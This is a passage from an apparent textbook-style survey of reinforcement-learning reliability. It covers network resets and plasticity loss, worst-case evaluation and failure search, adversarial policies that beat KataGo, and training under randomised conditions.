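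The two scores measure different things. Training covered at most an eighth of the possible combinations of start and goal, and many of the early moves were random. Without exploration, an agent on this grid always makes the same move from the same square, so it loops forever once it returns to a square it has already visited. During training, an occasional random move could break the loop, which may have hidden this fault.

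Dash found a test that needs less computation and detects much of this problem. It measures only the share of squares next to a goal from which the agent would step onto the goal. If that share is zero, the agent cannot reach the goal from any other square. When the share was half or less, Dash predicted that the agent would reach the goal from under a quarter of the starting squares. On the main grid, 92% of these predictions were correct, and they caught 93% of the goals with such low success. However, an agent can step onto the goal from every neighbouring square and still get stuck further away, so passing the test does not establish that the agent can reach the goal from those more distant squares. The grid is also tiny and the training very short, so the size of the gap between seeds may not carry over to larger tasks.

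### Using the best agent or reporting it

An engineer who needs one working agent can reasonably train 20 and keep the best, as long as it also passes a fresh test. But if a researcher reports the best seed's score as the algorithm's performance, readers will expect a similar score from their own run.

In the grid experiment, the algorithm's mean success rate is 0.44. If a researcher trained five agents and reported only the best, the published rate would be about 0.61 on average. With 20 agents, it would be 0.67. The published rate rises with the computing budget although the algorithm stays the same.

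Researchers can fairly treat "train five agents and keep the best" as a method in its own right. When they compare it with other algorithms, they have to count the training used in all five runs, give the other algorithms the same number of attempts, and repeat the whole procedure several times to measure how much its results vary.

### Lasting damage from early training

Restarting a whole run discards the agent's experience along with its weights. Nikishin and colleagues found that a failing agent's experience can be good and that the problem can be in its network. They call this problem *primacy bias*, a tendency to overfit early experience in a way that harms later learning.

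To test an extreme case, the researchers trained SAC to make a simulated four-legged robot run. After the agent had collected only 100 transitions, they updated its networks 100,000 times on them, then continued with ordinary training at one update per step. The agent still performed poorly after collecting and training on almost a million new transitions. Penalising large weights is a common protection against overfitting, but none of the eleven penalty strengths they tried undid the damage.

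The researchers also studied a more realistic failure. SAC performed poorly on the same task when it made nine updates per step. They then started a new agent with fresh weights, the same update rate and the failing agent's replay buffer. Over ten runs, the new agent improved rapidly and came close to the best possible performance.

The failing agent had therefore collected enough useful data, but its network could no longer learn from it. The shuffling walker, by contrast, had too little useful data. The new agent began with a large and varied buffer, whereas the original agent began with very little data, so the experiment doesn't show that the new agent's network was better from the start.

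### Resetting the network and keeping the buffer

The remedy follows from this experiment. At regular intervals, Nikishin and colleagues gave the last layers of the network new random weights, kept the replay buffer and went straight back to ordinary training. They tried this on three agents:

- SPR, an Atari agent from the DQN family that also learns to predict its own future features. They reset the last of its five layers every 20,000 steps.
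- SAC, which received the joint angles and speeds directly. They reset all of its networks every 200,000 steps.
- DrQ, the predecessor of DrQ-v2, which learns from camera images. They reset the last three of its seven layers every 200,000 steps.

The table gives interquartile means with 95% confidence intervals. On the Atari scale, 0 is random play and 1 is the human reference score. The maximum score on the robot tasks is 1,000.

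| Agent | Tasks | Seeds per task | Without resets | With resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPR | 26 Atari games | 20 | 0.380 (0.36–0.39) | 0.478 (0.46–0.51) |
| SAC | 10 robot tasks | 10 | 501 (389–609) | 656 (549–753) |
| DrQ | 19 robot tasks | 10 | 569 (475–662) | 762 (704–815) |

The intervals with and without resets don't overlap for SPR or DrQ. They do overlap for SAC, which makes a real improvement less certain but doesn't rule it out. The gains were also uneven across games. SPR scored higher with resets on 18 of the 26 games and lower on the other eight. Its mean score rose from 0.578 to 0.911, much more than its interquartile mean did, but one game, Up N Down, accounts for more than half of the increase in the mean.

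Nikishin and colleagues report the best result for each version of SAC over several settings, and the best setting differed between them. SAC did best with one update per step without resets and nine with resets. Resetting the weights takes almost no computation, but the agent with resets, which did better, performed nine times as many updates.

Another table holds the other settings fixed and varies only the number of updates per step:

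| SAC updates per environment step | Without resets | With resets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 401 |
| 9 | 459 | 628 |
| 32 | 301 | 651 |
| 128 | 149 | 584 |
| 256 | 39 | 520 |

At SAC's usual setting of one update per step, resets lowered the score, although the confidence intervals overlap. Resets helped more as the number of updates per step grew. They let the agent learn more from each step, whereas additional updates without resets made it worse.

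### What the resets repaired

Two DrQ runs show how resets can rescue a run that would otherwise fail. In one, the agent had to swing a pole upright on a cart and earned a reward only for success. It made no progress, although it had reached the goal in about 2% of its attempts. Those successes were in the buffer, but the critic had settled on a useless estimate and did not learn from them. In the other run, the agent had to make a walker stand, but its value estimates grew far too large and stayed that way for hundreds of thousands of steps. With resets, the agent learned a nearly optimal policy on both tasks. Nikishin and colleagues say such failures were frequent, but we can't tell how many the resets prevented from two examples or from the interquartile means, which exclude the worst runs.

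Further tests narrow down why resets work. DrQ did almost as well when the researchers restored the layers to their original starting weights instead of drawing new ones. This agrees with Bjorck and colleagues' finding that bad starting weights are not the cause. Emptying the replay buffer at each reset forced the agent to learn almost from scratch. Resetting only the optimiser's running averages made no difference.

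Other common protections against overfitting didn't work as well. A penalty on large weights lowered SAC's score from 501 to 412, and dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, lowered it to 219. Both also made DrQ worse.

How much of the network to reset depends on the agent. Resetting all of SPR's layers clearly hurt performance, probably because its early layers contain visual features that take a long time to learn. SAC receives joint angles directly and can relearn everything from the replay buffer. Nikishin and colleagues recommend three to ten resets per run, although a single reset was enough on some tasks.

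### Why a network loses its ability to learn

Later research treats primacy bias as one case of a wider problem, *plasticity loss*, in which a network becomes less able to learn from new data as training goes on. Klein, Luther and colleagues (2024), in *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define it by comparison with a fresh network:

plasticity loss = error of the old network after further training − error of a fresh network after the same training

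If an old network and a fresh one each get 10,000 updates on the same new data and end with errors of 0.30 and 0.10, the old network's plasticity loss is 0.20. The experiment that gave a failing agent's replay buffer to a new agent came close to testing directly for this loss.

A high replay ratio is probably not the root cause of plasticity loss. Klein and colleagues note that Double DQN loses plasticity on games such as Phoenix and Space Invaders even at an ordinary replay ratio, and they conclude that extra updates amplify the problem. They think the most likely cause is the constant change in the agent's data and bootstrapped targets. How these changes damage the network is less clear, but researchers have found three symptoms that often accompany plasticity loss.

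**Inactive units.** Many networks use ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. If a unit's input becomes negative for all the training data, its output and gradient are both zero, so it stops learning. A common measure of inactivity is a unit's average activity divided by the average for its layer. A unit is called *dormant* if this score is below a threshold. For example, if four units have average activities of 4, 3, 0.9 and 0.1, the layer's average is 2 and the last unit's score is 0.05, which makes it dormant at a threshold of 0.1.

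**Growing weights.** As the agent improves, the returns it must predict grow. With a squared-error loss, the gradient is proportional to the error, so large targets can cause large updates and make the weights grow. In networks with layer normalisation, larger weights also slow learning, because the output of a normalised layer doesn't depend on the overall size of its weights. If the weights grow tenfold, an update of the same size changes the layer's behaviour only about a tenth as much.

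**Collapsing features.** The last hidden layer may have hundreds of features that all begin to rise and fall together. The network then gives different states nearly the same description and can't easily learn different values for them. Researchers measure this with the *effective rank*, the smallest k for which

(σ₁ + … + σₖ) / (σ₁ + … + σ_d) ≥ 1 − δ

where the σ's, in decreasing order, indicate how strongly the features vary in each of d independent directions. If three directions have strengths of 90, 9 and 1, and δ is 0.01, the effective rank is 2.

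All three symptoms tend to appear in agents that perform poorly, but Klein and colleagues stress that researchers have rarely shown which of them cause the failure. Dormant units and a low effective rank often occur together, for example, and either could lead to the other. A reset gives the network small weights that keep most units active and produce varied features. This removes all three symptoms at once, so the success of resets doesn't show which ones caused the failure.

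Networks that have lost plasticity often have a sharply curved loss, which makes them hard to train, but this sharpness can't be the whole problem. In an Atari agent, an optimiser designed to avoid sharp curvature reduced it, but resets led to higher scores while leaving the curvature much greater.

### Resetting part of the network

If only some units in a layer have stopped learning, resetting the whole layer destroys useful knowledge. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues developed *continual backpropagation* (2024), which resets a few units at a time. As Klein and colleagues describe it, the method updates a score for each unit after every training step, based on the unit's activity and the size of its weights. It then resets a small percentage of units in each layer, choosing those with the lowest scores. A reset unit gets new random incoming weights, and its outgoing weights are set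 to zero so that it has no effect on the network's output at first. A counter keeps the method from resetting the unit again before it has had time to become useful.

Keeping scores for every unit at every step takes a lot of memory and computation. *Plasticine* (2025) explains that ReDo uses less of both because it looks for dormant units only at fixed intervals, using a single minibatch. ReDo considerably improved DQN on Atari games where dormant units are common. The gains were smaller for SAC on robot tasks, and other methods worked better for PPO.

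Another option is to reset every weight part of the way. A *soft reset* mixes the old weights θ with freshly drawn ones, ψ:

θ_new = αθ + (1 − α)ψ

With α = 0.8, a weight of 5 and a fresh value of −0.1 give a new weight of 3.98. If α is too high, the network doesn't recover its ability to learn, and if it is too low, the network forgets what it knew. Soft resets are especially useful for PPO because it has no replay buffer and would have to collect all of its experience again after a full reset.

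### The drop after each reset

A fully reset policy is close to random until the network has relearned. On a simulated running robot that SAC could already control well, Nikishin and colleagues saw performance drop at every reset and recover within a few thousand steps. If episodes last 1,000 steps, the robot runs poorly for several episodes after each reset. Resets therefore make a run unstable, with a large drawdown each time, even if they improve its final score.

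The temporary loss of performance after a reset hardly matters in a simulator, because nobody uses the agent during training and the engineer can save the best version, though it would be unwise to schedule a reset shortly before training ends. The loss matters much more if the agent learns while doing its job. A warehouse robot that resets its policy could drop what it is carrying or hit something in the minutes before it recovers. Resets might improve its average performance over the year, but they would make its worst minutes much worse.

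Nikishin and colleagues suggest two remedies but tested neither. The algorithm could train the new network on the stored experience before using it to act, or the agent could switch over gradually by mixing actions from the old and new policies.

*Sample-Efficient and Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning via Reset Deep Ensemble Agents* (Kim, Shin and colleagues, 2023) extends this by training several agents together and resetting them in turn, so that some always have experience since their last reset. At each step, every agent proposes an action, and the method favours those with a high estimated value, so a newly reset agent should rarely be in control. This directly addresses the drop in performance after a reset, but it multiplies the number of networks to train. It also relies on value estimates to filter out bad actions, and these estimates are often too high for unfamiliar actions.

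*Plasticity injection* avoids the sudden drop with a single agent. When learning stalls, the algorithm freezes the last part of the network, h, and adds two identical new copies with fresh weights, one of which it subtracts:

Q(s) = h_old(s) + h_new(s) − h_copy(s)

Only h_new continues to learn. At the moment of the change, the two new parts cancel exactly, so the agent's value estimates and behaviour stay the same. The method can also test for lost plasticity. If the agent starts improving again afterwards, it had probably lost plasticity. If it doesn't, the engineer should look for another cause, such as poor exploration.

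### Can normalisation replace resets?

Normalisation can prevent some of the damage that resets repair. Layer normalisation keeps units from becoming inactive and can revive those that already have. Klein and colleagues also report that an agent can recover from the extreme early training that Nikishin and colleagues devised if its critic scales its features to a fixed length. The agent can then perform as well as one that never had this early training. Penalties on large weights failed to undo the damage.

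*Hyperspherical Normalization for Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) goes further and claims that resets are no longer necessary. Its agent, SimbaV2, limits the size of both its weights and its features throughout training. The paper also gives a good reason to look for an alternative to resets, which is that they discard more useful knowledge and become harder to recover from as networks get larger. Supporting the claim would require showing both that the agent performs well without resets and that adding them does not improve its performance.

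Other results suggest that resets and normalisation can work together. *Balancing Expressivity and Robustness* (2025) tested SAC-style training with ten updates per step, using units whose response curve the network can adjust. On MetaWorld, a collection of tasks for a simulated robot arm, the best combination tested used both spectral normalisation and resets. Klein and colleagues list resets with layer normalisation among the combinations that work particularly well for SAC. Three of the six leading combined methods they examined still use full resets. Researchers are also still developing new variants. For example, *Calibrated Partial Resets* (2026) aims to prevent collapse in agents that have to keep learning as their tasks change.

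Klein and colleagues advise trying layer or spectral normalisation first and adding soft resets if the agent still stops learning. This order is sensible because normalisation adds little computation and causes no drop in performance during training. But normalisation is not a safe default for every task. Layer normalisation helped greatly on a difficult simulated dog task but made results worse on MetaWorld, and spectral normalisation lowered the average return in Bjorck and colleagues' tests. Nobody can yet predict from a task's properties which remedy it needs, so the engineer has to compare them on the task itself, with enough seeds to notice the runs that fail.

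## Worst-case performance of a trained agent

A restart or a reset can save a training run that would have failed, but the resulting agent may still fall on ice. Checking for such failures requires measuring the agent's worst-case performance, which is its lowest performance over a stated set. The claim this measurement supports depends on what kind of things the set contains.

| What varies | Example for the walking robot | What a good worst case would mean |
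|---|---|---|
| Chance events | A motor slips at random | No run of bad luck makes the robot fall |
| Start states | It starts in a crouch or leaning to one side | It can recover from any of these poses |
| Environment settings | Friction, slope, weight of the legs | It can walk on any of these floors and with any of these bodies |
| Sensor errors | The tilt reading is up to two degrees off | Errors of this size don't bring it down |
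| Opponents | Another robot pushes it | None of these opponents can knock it over |

An agent's worst-case performance is its minimum performance over a chosen set of situations, so it depends on what the set includes. A walking robot that recovers from every starting pose may still fall when its tilt sensor is two degrees off. Adding situations can lower the minimum but never raise it, so a manufacturer could improve its worst-case figure by leaving out icy floors. A set is too wide if it includes a floor on which no robot could stand, because every policy fails there and the minimum no longer separates good policies from bad ones.

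### A policy with a better average and a worse minimum

Suppose policy A returns 100 in 99 episodes out of 100 and −1,000 in the remaining one, while policy B always returns 85. Their means are

A: 0.99 × 100 + 0.01 × (−1,000) = 89

B: 85

A's average return is four points higher than B's, but B has the better worst case over chance events, at 85 compared with −1,000 for A. B also has the better CVaR at 5%, which is the average return over the worst 5% of episodes. It is −120 for A and at least 85 for B.

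Now suppose A's bad episodes are the ones on ice. A's worst case is still −1,000 if the set contains both a dry floor and an icy one. If the set contains only the dry floor, A's worst case is 100, and A beats B in the worst case as well as on average.

### Robust decision processes

Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the expected return in one environment. A *robust decision process* replaces that environment with a set of them. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, trace this approach to Iyengar (2005) and to Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005), who wanted policies that still work when the estimated probabilities of moving between states are somewhat wrong. The objective is

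max over π of min over P in 𝒫 of E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

where π is the policy, P gives the probability of each next state, and 𝒫 contains every version of P within the error tolerance. For each policy, the inner part finds the environment with the lowest expected return. The outer part then picks the policy whose lowest value is highest. Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues (2024), in *RRLS*, use the same idea to define robust reinforcement learning in general, and Tanabe, Sato and colleagues, in *Max-Min Off-Policy Actor-Critic Method Focusing on Worst-Case Robustness to Model Misspecification*, apply it to policies trained in a simulator that doesn't match the real world exactly.

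In the example, suppose nobody knows A's exact failure rate, q. A's expected return is 100 − 1,100q, which drops below 85 once q exceeds about 1.4%. If the set includes failure rates up to 1.2%, A's worst expected return is 86.8, and A is the better choice under the robust objective. If it includes rates up to 2%, A's worst expected return is 78, and B is the better choice.

The robust objective still averages over chance events within each environment, so it can accept a policy that occasionally scores −1,000. Taking the minimum over chance events as well would reject A even if it failed only once in a billion episodes. Cohen and Hutter mention an early algorithm that did this, and a 2003 study in which such extreme pessimism did more harm than good. Almost any useful movement has a tiny chance of ending badly, so a walker trained this way might never take a step.

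Another choice is whether the environment can change during an episode. In the static version, the floor's friction stays the same throughout, while in the dynamic version it can change at every step. The dynamic version is at least as hard for any given policy, because constant friction is one of the possible sequences. *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems* (2024) argues that the two versions are equivalent under mild conditions.

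Cohen and Hutter mainly criticise these methods for needing approximately correct probabilities for every state. The agent would have to observe the failures it is supposed to avoid to get those probabilities. Cohen and Hutter instead propose an idealised agent that considers possible models of the world, starting with those it thinks most probable, until their probabilities add up to a chosen total, such as 95%. It then plans for the worst of these models. A higher total makes the agent more cautious. Nobody can compute this agent exactly, but it illustrates one way to choose which models to plan for when the designer can't list every danger.

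### Why random testing misses rare failures

The obvious way to look for failures is to run the agent many times. If the agent fails with probability p, the chance that n independent episodes contain no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean test:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

An engineer who sees no failures in 1,000 episodes can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3 in 1,000. With only 100 test episodes, policy A has a 37% chance of showing no failures, and its measured average would then be 100 instead of 89.

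*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a self-driving car company for which one accident outweighs the benefit of 100 million miles without one. The company would have to test the car for at least 100 million miles. By the 3/n rule, it would need 300 million miles without an accident to be 95% confident that the accident rate is below one per 100 million miles.

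The bound also assumes that test situations are drawn from the same distribution as those in real use. For example, a thousand episodes without a fall on a dry floor do not bound how often the walker will fall on ice.

### Searching for failures

An evaluator can search for situations that make an agent fail, rather than wait for failures to turn up. Ruderman, Everett and colleagues did this in *Uncovering Surprising Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning via Worst-Case Analysis*, using agents that navigate mazes from a first-person view. The agents scored well on average over randomly generated mazes. The researchers then optimised the layout to make the agents do badly, and found surprisingly simple mazes in which the agents failed to reach the goal.

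A search like this needs some signal to follow, and rare failures provide almost none because nearly every episode ends well. Uesato and colleagues therefore used weaker versions of the same agent from earlier in training. These fail much more often, and often from situations similar to those in which the finished agent fails. They trained a network on records from the training run to predict whether an agent would fail, given the starting situation and the stage of training. To search, they drew many ordinary starting situations, ran the finished agent only from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until it failed.

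The predictor only needs to rank the poses correctly by failure rate. If early agents fail a hundred times as often as the finished one but from the same poses, the predicted rates are far too high but the ranking is still correct.

They tested five agents on each of two simulated tasks. In one, a car had to drive round a track without hitting a wall, and the shape of the track varied. In the other, a humanoid had to stay standing, and its starting pose varied. The table gives the median number of episodes needed to find one failure.

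| Task | Random testing | Search with the predictor | Median reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 | 5 | 198-fold |
| Humanoid | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100-fold |

A random test of the typical humanoid would need about 330,000 episodes to have a 95% chance of finding a fall, more than the agent used in training. A test of 1,000 episodes would have less than a 1% chance. Random testing took 77 hours on average to find a fall, whereas the search took six minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor.

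The researchers also tried the simpler method of replaying the starting poses that had caused falls during training. On the humanoid, this usually found a failure after about 10,000 episodes. But it found none for one of the five agents, because an agent can learn to handle the exact poses it has practised and still fall from others.

Testing mostly in difficult situations exaggerates the failure rate unless the evaluator corrects for it. Suppose awkward poses make up 1% of normal starts but half of the tests. Each fall from an awkward pose then counts as 0.01/0.5 = 0.02 of a fall, and the estimated rate is right on average. With this correction, Uesato and colleagues could estimate the humanoid's failure rate to within a factor of three, with 95% confidence, from 15,000 episodes instead of 510,000. The gain is smaller than for finding a single failure because a good estimate has to cover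 all the ways the agent fails.

Predictor-guided testing helps an engineer choose the best of several trained agents. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of the humanoid agent saved at different points in training. Random testing found no failures in 36 of them, so it couldn't rank those. Predictor-guided testing selected a version that failed less than a third as often as the one selected by random testing.

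The main weakness is the assumption that early agents fail in ways related to the finished agent's failures. If the finished agent has a flaw that none of its predecessors had, the predictor may steer the search away from it. More generally, finding a failure proves that the worst case is at least that bad, but finding none is only weak evidence that the agent has no serious failures.

### Adversarial agents against KataGo

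In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and a player captures a group of stones by surrounding it completely. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, learned by playing against itself. Before each move it searches through possible continuations, and the number of *visits* measures how much it searches. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) estimates that KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans at 4,096 visits per move.

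The researchers trained a second program, the *adversary*, to beat KataGo. The adversary started from random weights and played against a frozen copy of KataGo. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The researchers could run that network on any position but could not use its weights.

Their first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search, and its training used 0.13% as much computation as KataGo's. When a hand-written rule kept KataGo from passing early, the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

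The researchers then trained a new adversary against the protected version, using about 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. This adversary exploits a different weakness by leading KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group, then surrounding and capturing it. For most of the game, KataGo's network typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and the estimate often collapses just one move before the capture.

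| KataGo's search per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None, with the passing rule | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits, with the passing rule | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 visits, without it | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million visits, without it | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million visits, without it | 50 | 72% |

More search helps, but ten million visits can take over an hour per move even on a fast home computer.

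The adversary beats KataGo, which beats professionals, but it loses to human amateurs. KataGo's weakness therefore does not show up in games against strong conventional players. Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on the team, studied the adversary's games and learned to play the ring attack himself. He won over 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online, and even won after giving it a nine-stone head start.

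By contrast, in July 2026 the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, played KataGo with a two-stone head start. According to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026), he won 2–1 after months of preparation and still said he couldn't be confident of beating it consistently on those terms. The two contests used different versions and conditions, but Shin needed a handicap to win by ordinary play, while an expert who knew the exploit could win even after giving KataGo a handicap.

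### Three defences and the attacks that beat them

A Go program's worst result against all possible opponents is not a useful measure, because every program that plays imperfectly loses to some opponent. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) therefore uses narrower tests. A robust program should not make losing blunders that a human would avoid, and training an opponent to beat it should take a lot of computation. The paper tests three defences by training new adversaries against each.

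KataGo's developers had already added the first defence. From December 2022, they started a small share of its training games, initially 0.08%, from positions with a ring attack in progress. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but Wang and colleagues trained it further and got its win rate back up to 47% at 4,096 visits. For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo to beat it, for nine rounds. For the third, they used a different type of network.

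| Defended program | New attack | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo trained on ring positions, December 2023 | Modified ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo trained on ring positions, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring with a small group inside | 65,536 | 42% |
| The same | Long ring, from a separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
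| Program with a vision transformer | Ring on a crowded board | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, KataGo gives up two stones for no reason and then cannot recapture because of the rule against repeating a position. The other successful attacks all use rings of stones that look similar to a human.

The defences made attacks harder. The modified ring attack on the December 2023 version won 65% of games at 4,096 visits but only 27% at 65,536, according to *Beyond the Board*, an account by the research institute FAR.AI. The separately trained adversary in the fifth row won 4% at 4,096 visits. Each defence also protected well against adversaries that did not change. But new attacks often needed little computation. Training the fifth-row adversary, for example, took less than 5% of the computation used for the program it beat.

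Replacing KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer tested whether convolution explains the vulnerability. The convolutional network processes the board in small neighbourhoods, and KataGo's developer suggested that it determines whether a group is safe by a local rule that fails on large rings. A vision transformer can relate distant parts of the board directly. The transformer program reached roughly the level of top human players but was still vulnerable, so convolution can't be the whole explanation. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play training, because a program that only plays against copies of itself may never see the positions that would expose its mistake, but they did not test this.

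A mixture of the two network types may do better. Tseng and colleagues mention a study in which a mixed network resisted ring positions better than a similar convolutional network, though not completely. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) also tests mixed networks against the original ring adversary, which is an easier test than a new adversary trained against the defence. The newest KataGo version that Tseng and colleagues tested is from May 2024, so their results don't show how well the version Shin played would resist ring positions.

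Training an adversary to find weaknesses also takes a lot of computation. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) presents MADRID, which searches for game settings where a policy does badly without training an adversary. It keeps a varied collection of settings as it searches, so it can find several different weaknesses.

### Are these failures artificial?

Someone who uses KataGo to review their own games can reasonably ignore the ring attack. Such rings hardly ever arise in normal play, and Wang and colleagues know of nobody who exploited the weakness in the years before their work. Their adversary also needed more than 2,000 GPU-days of computation and could query its victim's network without limit.

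However, rarity protects an agent only if nobody is trying to make it fail. After the attack became public, people used it by hand to beat several other Go programs, including FineArt, whose code is not public. An attacker can therefore develop an attack on an open program and use it on a closed one. The adversary itself transferred less well. With no further training, it won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs, and 2.5% against the transformer program at 512 visits. These rates are low, but a player weaker than an amateur would normally win almost none of these games. All of these programs learned by self-play in much the same way, so the results are weak evidence about transfer between agents with less in common. In Ruderman and colleagues' maze experiments, failures transferred even between agents with substantially different network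 architectures.

Attackers typically create sensor errors by computing a tiny change to the image that has a large effect on the agent's actions. No real camera would produce exactly that change. But in Atari agents, *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs* (2021) found that the changes an agent is most sensitive to are strongly related from one state to another. Agents trained to resist attacks also shared these sensitivities with ordinary agents. Korkmaz, in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, reports that harmful changes are plentiful and that more natural alterations can produce them without access to the network. These results make accidental failures more plausible, but they don't measure how often a working camera would cause one.

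The clearest evidence of failures without an adversary comes from Uesato and colleagues, who searched for failures using only tracks and poses from the distribution the agents would normally face. The search found failures sooner, but the agents would eventually have met them anyway. Over a million ordinary episodes, the typical driving agent would crash about 1,000 times and the typical humanoid would fall about nine times.

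## Training under randomised or adversarially chosen conditions

Engineers can search for situations where a finished agent fails, and they can also include difficult situations in its training. The simplest method is to vary the training conditions at random. Other methods choose conditions that the agent handles badly.

### What varies, and when

In *domain randomisation*, the training program draws the properties of the environment at random from a chosen range. For the walking robot, it might draw the friction of the floor, the slope and the weight of the legs at the start of each episode. These stay the same until the episode ends, and then the program draws new ones. The rest of the algorithm doesn't change. If θ is one set of properties, Λ the distribution they come from and V(π; θ) the policy's expected return under θ, training tries to maximise

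E over θ ~ Λ of V(π; θ)

*Start-state randomisation* keeps the physics the same and varies only how an episode begins. A simulated walker might start in a crouch, leaning to one side or in the middle of a stride. This technique overlaps with randomising the environment, because a new maze counts as a new start state if the state includes the positions of the walls.

Varying the layout during training rules out solutions that work in only one layout. If an agent has to cross a bridge that is always in the same place, it can memorise the moves "right, right, up" or learn to look for the bridge, and both earn the same reward. If the bridge can be in any of ten places, the memorised moves succeed one time in ten and looking succeeds every time, so the reward favours looking. However, a large network could also memorise ten separate routes, so the number of different layouts matters as well as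 their range.

### A bridge shifted by one cell

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) tested agents trained without varied conditions. The agents had to cross a lava lake by a bridge on a small grid. They lost 1 point for each step and earned 50 for reaching the goal, and an episode lasted at most 100 steps. They trained on a single layout and were tested with the bridge moved up or down by one cell.

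Leike and colleagues trained Rainbow and A2C, an on-policy actor-critic algorithm, for a million steps each. In the test, Rainbow averaged −72.5 and A2C −78.5, while a direct walk to the goal scores well above zero. Some agents walked straight into the lava, and others bumped into the same wall until time ran out. Because A2C's training was unstable, the researchers removed the worst quarter of their 20 runs per algorithm before averaging, so these scores aren't the result of a few failed runs.

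Leike and colleagues describe two kinds of policy that would pass the lava test. One detects the lava and steers around it. The other stays as far from the lava as it can in the training layout, which leaves a margin if the lake is slightly different in the test. Training on many shifted lakes would also help, but they point out that the test would then require little generalisation. It would only check whether the agent had learned the range of layouts it was trained on.

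### Unseen mazes with familiar dangers

Even within such a range, an agent can fail on layouts it hasn't seen. In *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*, Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019) trained agents on a limited number of environments and tested them on new ones from the same distribution. Each gridworld had 25 cells, including one lava cell and one goal cell. In the harder version, the agent saw only the cells around it and uncovered the map as it moved. The researchers classed stepping on lava as a catastrophe and running out of time as an acceptable failure.

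DQN still walked into lava on unseen maps after training on 1,000 maps, and agents that were perfect on their training maps could fail dangerously on new ones. Kenton and colleagues then tried some simple changes, including an *ensemble* of nine DQN agents trained from different starting weights. The ensemble averages the agents' value estimates and takes the action with the highest average. If one agent wrongly gives a high value to moving into lava, the other eight usually outweigh it.

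Another was a *blocker*, a separate network trained on the agent's past experience to predict the probability that an action leads directly to a catastrophe. If that probability is above a threshold, the blocker rejects the action and checks the agent's next choice. If it rejects every action, the episode ends.

Both changes significantly reduced catastrophes, even when there were few training maps. However, no agent solved every unseen map, and with more than 100 training maps, the agent with the blocker solved fewer unseen maps than plain DQN. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the blocker rejected safe moves.

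The improvement did not carry over to a harder environment, a simplified version of the video game CoinRun in which the agent runs and jumps over lava to reach a coin. Kenton and colleagues trained five PPO agents on each of four sets of 10, 25, 50 and 200 levels, respectively. They combined the five by majority vote or by averaging their policies. Neither method significantly reduced catastrophes compared with a single agent, although there was a slight improvement with 10 levels.

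A likely reason is that danger in CoinRun unfolds over several steps. In the gridworld, one wrong step leads into the lava, so correcting that step is enough. In CoinRun, a jump can take about five steps to land, and the agent can't change course in mid-air. OATML, the Oxford research group behind the study, adds in a blog post that an ensemble may follow one agent's plan at one step and another's at the next. For example, it might begin one agent's long run-up, then switch to another's plan and jump too early, although either agent would have crossed safely on its own.

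The ensemble was still useful for predicting catastrophes. Kenton and colleagues based their predictions on the average of the five agents' value estimates and on how much the estimates disagreed. With 10 training levels, disagreement improved the predictions one step ahead. It helped less ten steps ahead or with more training levels. This limits its usefulness in this game, because the agent is already in the air one step before it lands in the lava.

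### What an average leaves out

Training on more layouts makes them harder to memorise, but it also reduces each layout's effect on the average return. With 1,000 equally likely layouts and returns from 0 to 1, an agent that scores 1 on 999 of them and 0 on the last still averages 0.999. Fixing that failure would raise the average by only 0.001, which is often much smaller than the noise between runs. The agent also rarely practises the layout it fails on. If each update uses 256 random layouts, 77% of updates don't include it.

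*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result for agents that pursue the wrong goal. Suppose a wrong goal leads to the right behaviour in most training layouts, and the rest make up a share α of training. Suppose also that training stops once the policy's average return is within ε of the best possible. If α is no larger than ε, a policy that follows the wrong goal everywhere can meet this condition. The theorem doesn't show that training will find such a policy.

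### Training on the worst fraction

One remedy is to optimise CVaR, the average over the worst fraction of outcomes, instead of the average over all outcomes. EPOpt, which Rajeswaran and colleagues introduced in 2017, does this in simulation. It might randomly draw 100 robots of different weights on different floors, run one episode with each, and update the policy using only the ten episodes with the lowest returns.

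Suppose the walker falls on icy floors, which make up 5% of the range. Ice then accounts for 5% of the training data in ordinary domain randomisation, but about half of it when training uses only the worst ten episodes in every 100. Training on the worst 10% does less for very rare failures. If the walker fails on one layout in 1,000, the worst 10% consists of 100 layouts, and the average success rate over them is still 0.99.

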